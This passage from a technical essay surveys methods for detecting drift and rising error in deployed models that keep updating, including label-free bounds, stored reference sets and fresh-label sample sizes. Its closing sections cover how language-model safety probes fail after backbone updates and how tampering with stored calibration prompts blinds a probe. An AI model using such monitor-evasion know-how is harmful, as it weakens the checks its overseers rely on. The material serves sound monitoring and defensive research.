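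Averaging over the whole deployment also delays the alarm. If the error rate is 10% for 10,000 predictions and then jumps to 30%, the average takes about 3,300 more predictions to pass 15%, even if every label is available and the test adds no margins. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a faster version that starts a new test at every time step and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. This version has no lifetime limit on false alarms, so engineers judge it by the average time until the first false alarm.

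The test was designed for a frozen model, but Schirmer and colleagues show that its guarantee also holds for a model that updates, as long as each error is attributed to the version that made the prediction.

### A second model that predicts errors

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the labels with a second model, an error estimator trained on labelled data to predict how large the main model's error will be on each input. Its predictions are usually poor. In their tests on tabular data, the estimators explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors.

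The method uses only a cutoff on the estimator's predictions, because even a poor estimator can still separate large errors from small ones. Amoukou and colleagues use labelled data to choose the cutoff that catches the most large errors while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags. The monitor tracks the share of live inputs whose predictions are above the cutoff. Its limit on false alarms holds if false flags don't become more common after deployment.

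In one set of tests, they removed a group from the main model's training data and gradually brought it back after deployment. The monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. In another, they trained models on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, then applied them to other states and years. The monitor detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, with 2% false alarms.

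The two detection rates aren't directly comparable. In the first set, a shift counted as harmful only if the same kind of test could detect it from the true errors, whereas in the census data any increase in error counted as harmful. The first set was also easier because the estimator's training data included the groups that the main model had not seen.

The estimator's output depends only on the input, which is a more basic problem for a system that keeps learning. If an update makes the main model collapse while the inputs stay the same, the estimator still flags the same share of them. Retraining the estimator on the new version's errors would fix this, but that requires labels.

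### Uncertainty with a moving threshold

Schirmer and colleagues therefore use the model's own uncertainty, which does respond to updates. They flag a prediction when its uncertainty, one minus the top probability, exceeds a cutoff. Their lower bound on the error rate is the share of live predictions flagged minus the share of the original labelled predictions that were flagged but correct. They assume that false flags grow by no more than the errors that go unflagged.

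Suppose 5% of the original predictions were flagged but correct. The table shows 1,000 live predictions before and after a series of updates that make the model more confident but no more accurate. The table omits the statistical margins, which would lower both bounds slightly.

| | Before the updates | After the updates |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and flagged | 360 | 95 |
| Correct but flagged | 40 | 5 |
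| Wrong but not flagged | 20 | 285 |
| True error rate | 38% | 38% |
| Share flagged | 40% | 10% |
| Lower bound on the error rate | 35% | 5% |

An alarm set at 15% would go off before the updates but not after them. Both bounds are still correct, but the guarantee limits false alarms, not missed drift.

To keep the flags informative, Schirmer and colleagues run 1,000 labelled examples from the original data through the model after every update. They then choose the cutoff with the highest F1 score:

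F1 = 2 × caught errors / (2 × caught errors + missed errors + false flags).

In the earlier example of ten predictions, an update left every uncertainty below the cutoff of 0.30. Any cutoff between 0.02 and 0.10 would flag all four errors and no correct predictions, for an F1 score of 1. The stored examples can be used to find such a cutoff if the update changed uncertainty on them in the same way as on live data.

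### How well the moving threshold works

Schirmer and colleagues tested four adaptation methods: Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT. They used a tolerance of 5 points and allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm. The monitor correctly raised no alarm on ordinary photographs or on satellite images from later years, where the error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance. On photographs with heavy noise, it raised an alarm within 25 batches of 32 images for every method. It also detected the higher error rate on school portraits from later decades.

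A simpler monitor that treated average uncertainty as the error rate missed the rise on the portraits for every method and raised a false alarm for CoTTA on ordinary photographs. The test of Amoukou and colleagues missed the heavy noise in three of five cases when uncertainty replaced their error estimator. The new monitor performed about the same with 100 stored examples as with 1,000, except that it was slightly slower to detect a gradual shift.

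The monitor also detected a collapse that Schirmer and colleagues caused by running Tent with a very high learning rate on slightly noisy photographs. Within a few steps the model gave every image the same answer, and the alarm went off shortly afterwards. The researchers had raised the tolerance to 20 points so that the noise alone would not trigger the alarm.

The stored labels probably explain why the lower bound jumps even though a collapsed model is usually confident. A model that gives one answer to everything is wrong about nearly all 1,000 stored examples, so the cutoff with the best F1 score flags nearly everything. If live predictions have similar uncertainties, almost all of them are flagged too, and the lower bound jumps. The warning comes from the labels rather than the confidence itself, because the labels show that even very low uncertainty now goes with errors.

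The alarm missed severe shifts when used with T3A and STAD, which adapt only a model's last layer. Both methods rescale that layer at every step, and Schirmer and colleagues believe this gives all images nearly the same uncertainty early in adaptation. No uncertainty cutoff can then separate right from wrong predictions. Replacing uncertainty with the distance between an image's features and the nearest class's typical features gave much tighter bounds. But an engineer has to know that the replacement is needed, and checking the assumption behind the bound requires labels from the live data.

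### What stored examples can't show

Stored examples reveal damage that extends to the original data, but a model can stay accurate on that data and still fail on new inputs. Suppose an update makes a model 99% confident in wrong answers about night-time photographs but doesn't change its answers about the stored daytime ones. The cutoff stays the same, the night-time errors fall below it, and the lower bound drops.

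In the tests of AETTA, accuracy on labelled original images was an excellent guide to the performance of the collapsed EATA models but a poor guide to that of CoTTA, which still handled clean images well. Stored labels also become outdated when the correct answers change. A hospital that keeps last year's cases as its reference would see no problem with a model that ignores this year's guidelines.

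Stored examples don't need to resemble the live data closely if they are used only to detect collapse. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) describes an adaptation method that keeps a bank with one entry per class and periodically classifies the whole bank with the current model. It tracks the largest share of entries that receive the same answer. With 1,000 classes, this share is 0.1% for a model that gets every entry right and 100% for one that has collapsed onto a single answer.

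Unlike the concentration measure of Lim and colleagues, the bank can distinguish a collapsed model from a stream that really contains few classes, because the bank's mix of classes stays the same even when a wildlife camera photographs only deer. But the share does not measure accuracy, because a model that swapped the names of every pair of classes would still give varied answers.

### Other fixed points

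Engineers can also compare a learning model with references outside it. The table sets out what each costs and what it misses.

| Reference | Main cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Stored labelled examples | Rerunning them after each update | Errors that occur only on new data |
| Frozen copy of the model | Running two models on live data | Errors that both versions make |
| Separate model | Training or buying it, and running it | Errors it shares or doesn't recognise |
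| Observed outcomes | Waiting for them | Harm done in the meantime, and cases with no recorded outcome |
| Random sample of fresh labels | Paying people to label | Small changes and rare cases |

A frozen copy is useful because learning can remove the evidence of drift from a model. The frozen forecaster's errors revealed lasting changes that the learning filter's errors did not, and a drop in confidence relative to the original model was a much better indicator of Tent's mistakes than Tent's own confidence. But disagreement between the old and new versions doesn't show which is right, because an update that corrects 5% of the answers changes as many predictions as one that spoils 5%.

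Once the outcomes are known, a frozen copy can also show whether learning has helped. Han and colleagues compared their filter with frozen forecasters. When the filter received the outcomes immediately, it improved the forecasts in 12 of 15 comparisons, but on the weather stream its errors were 2.9 to 22 times as large as the frozen model's. An engineer who tracked only the filter's errors would not know that switching it off there would reduce them.

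A separate model can't become more confident just because the monitored model does, which is also why cross-model entropy is appealing as a reward for language models. But the separate model can still share the monitored model's errors, and a language model trained against it may learn to exploit it.

Observed outcomes, such as a robot's next sensor reading, are a more reliable check because no update to the model alters them. But they arrive only after the system has acted, and they can be incomplete. A bank learns whether the borrowers it accepted repay their loans, but not whether those it rejected would have. If an update changes who gets a loan, it also changes which errors the bank can observe.

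### How many fresh labels are enough?

A random sample avoids this selection because every live case has the same chance of receiving a label. The number of labels needed depends mainly on the size of the change. Suppose the normal error rate is 10%, and an engineer wants a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 15% with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. The normal approximation in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, leads to

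n = ( (1.645 √(0.10 × 0.90) + 1.282 √(0.15 × 0.85)) / 0.05 )² ≈ 362.

The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 correspond to the 5% and 90% in the engineer's requirements. The engineer would label 362 random cases and raise an alarm if the model got 46 or more wrong. Detecting a rise to 20% takes about 100 labels, but detecting a rise to 11% takes about 8,000.

This calculation assumes that the original error rate is known exactly and that the engineer runs the test once. Repeating the test every week for a year would give a 93% chance of at least one false alarm. A betting test limits this risk. It starts with a wealth of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 for each wrong prediction and by 0.944 for each correct one, and raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 20. The bets are fair when the error rate is 10%, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

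If the error rate rises to 15% at the start, the gambler's wealth reaches 20 after about 245 labels on average, which is fewer than 362. If the rise comes after 1,000 labels at the normal rate, the gambler has typically lost so much that detection takes roughly 900 more labels. Dividing the initial wealth among gamblers who start at different times, as Liu and colleagues do, reduces this delay.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, stretch a small number of labels by adding guesses from a second model. They first measure how often the monitored model disagrees with the second model on unlabelled inputs. They then use the labelled inputs to correct this figure:

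estimated error rate = disagreement on unlabelled inputs + (true error rate − disagreement) on labelled inputs.

Suppose the two models disagree on 12% of 1,500 unlabelled images. On 100 labelled images they disagree 14 times, and the monitored model is wrong 20 times. Its estimated error rate is 12% + (20% − 14%) = 18%. The correction in parentheses removes the second model's bias on average, so the limit on false alarms doesn't depend on how good that model's guesses are. Better guesses do make the estimate less noisy.

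In one experiment, image noise slowly increased while one labelled and 15 unlabelled images were available at each step. The error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. The monitor that used both kinds of image raised an alarm at about step 760, and one that used only the labelled images did so at about step 800. The label-free monitor of Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage because it recalculates its cutoff only after the model is updated, and this model was frozen. The combined monitor's lead of about 40 steps is small, which suggests that most of the useful information came from the labels.

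Labeling a random sample is a poor way to check on rare events. To detect that its classifier had started to miss 15% of frauds instead of 10%, the card-fraud company would need about 362 confirmed frauds. Since only 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, a random sample would have to include about 181,000 payments. Investigators could concentrate on payments that some other system flags, but the sample would then miss any fraud that neither system flags.

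### Frozen monitors that read a changing model

Freezing the monitor is not enough if its inputs come from the model that changes. Many safety classifiers, for example, use a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text, to classify the text as harmful or harmless. Updating the language model changes the embeddings, even if the classifier stays the same.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from such embeddings, then added disturbances to imitate updates. The classifier's AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, which is chance, while its average confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73. Most of its wrong answers still had confidence above 0.8.

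Sahoo and colleagues conclude that monitoring average confidence would not reliably reveal the failure. That is true if an engineer reads confidence as accuracy, because a confidence of 0.73 suggests a 27% error rate when the actual rate was 48%. But a change detector could detect the 0.12 drop in average confidence. By the formula given earlier, ADWIN would raise an alarm with roughly 1,100 predictions on each side of the change.

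The experiment also gives little evidence of how often real updates cause such failures. The disturbances were simulated, and Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. The simulated disturbances were also larger than the paper suggests when it equates a disturbance of 0.02 with a turn of about one degree. In the main version, the noise has that size in each of about 900 dimensions, so it adds up to 60% of the embedding's length and turns the embedding by about 31 degrees.

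*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested monitors under actual updates to two language models. The monitors were probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and refusals. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the technique. Probes for private information degraded most and probes for refusals least.

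Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still encoded in a different form. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels, by running the same texts through both versions of the model and learning a map from the new activations to the old ones. This repaired all 111 damaged cases that Duan selected for the test.

A probe that still ranks texts correctly can be unusable at its old threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* examined 16 public updates, mostly with probes at the depth where they had worked best before the update. At that depth, AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, although it fell by up to 0.11 at other depths. Yet after one update, the share of harmless prompts that the probe flagged at the best depth rose from 1% to 15%. After another, the share of harmful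 prompts it caught fell from 74% to 37%.

The remedy resembles that of Schirmer and colleagues. Engineers keep a set of harmless prompts, run them through each new version and move the threshold until the probe again flags 1% of them. In the nine comparisons that tested this, the false-alarm rate on other harmless prompts returned to within 2% of its target, in relative terms. So the prompts have to stay fixed while the threshold moves. Resetting the threshold does not guarantee that the probe catches as many harmful prompts as before. For the update with the most false alarms, it caught 40% of them before the update and 35% after the reset.

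The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. In a set of 1,000, the threshold lies near the tenth-highest score. When the researchers replaced ten harmless prompts with the ten highest-scoring harmful ones, those ten filled the 1% allowed above the threshold, and the threshold rose above the score of every harmless prompt. The probe then caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.
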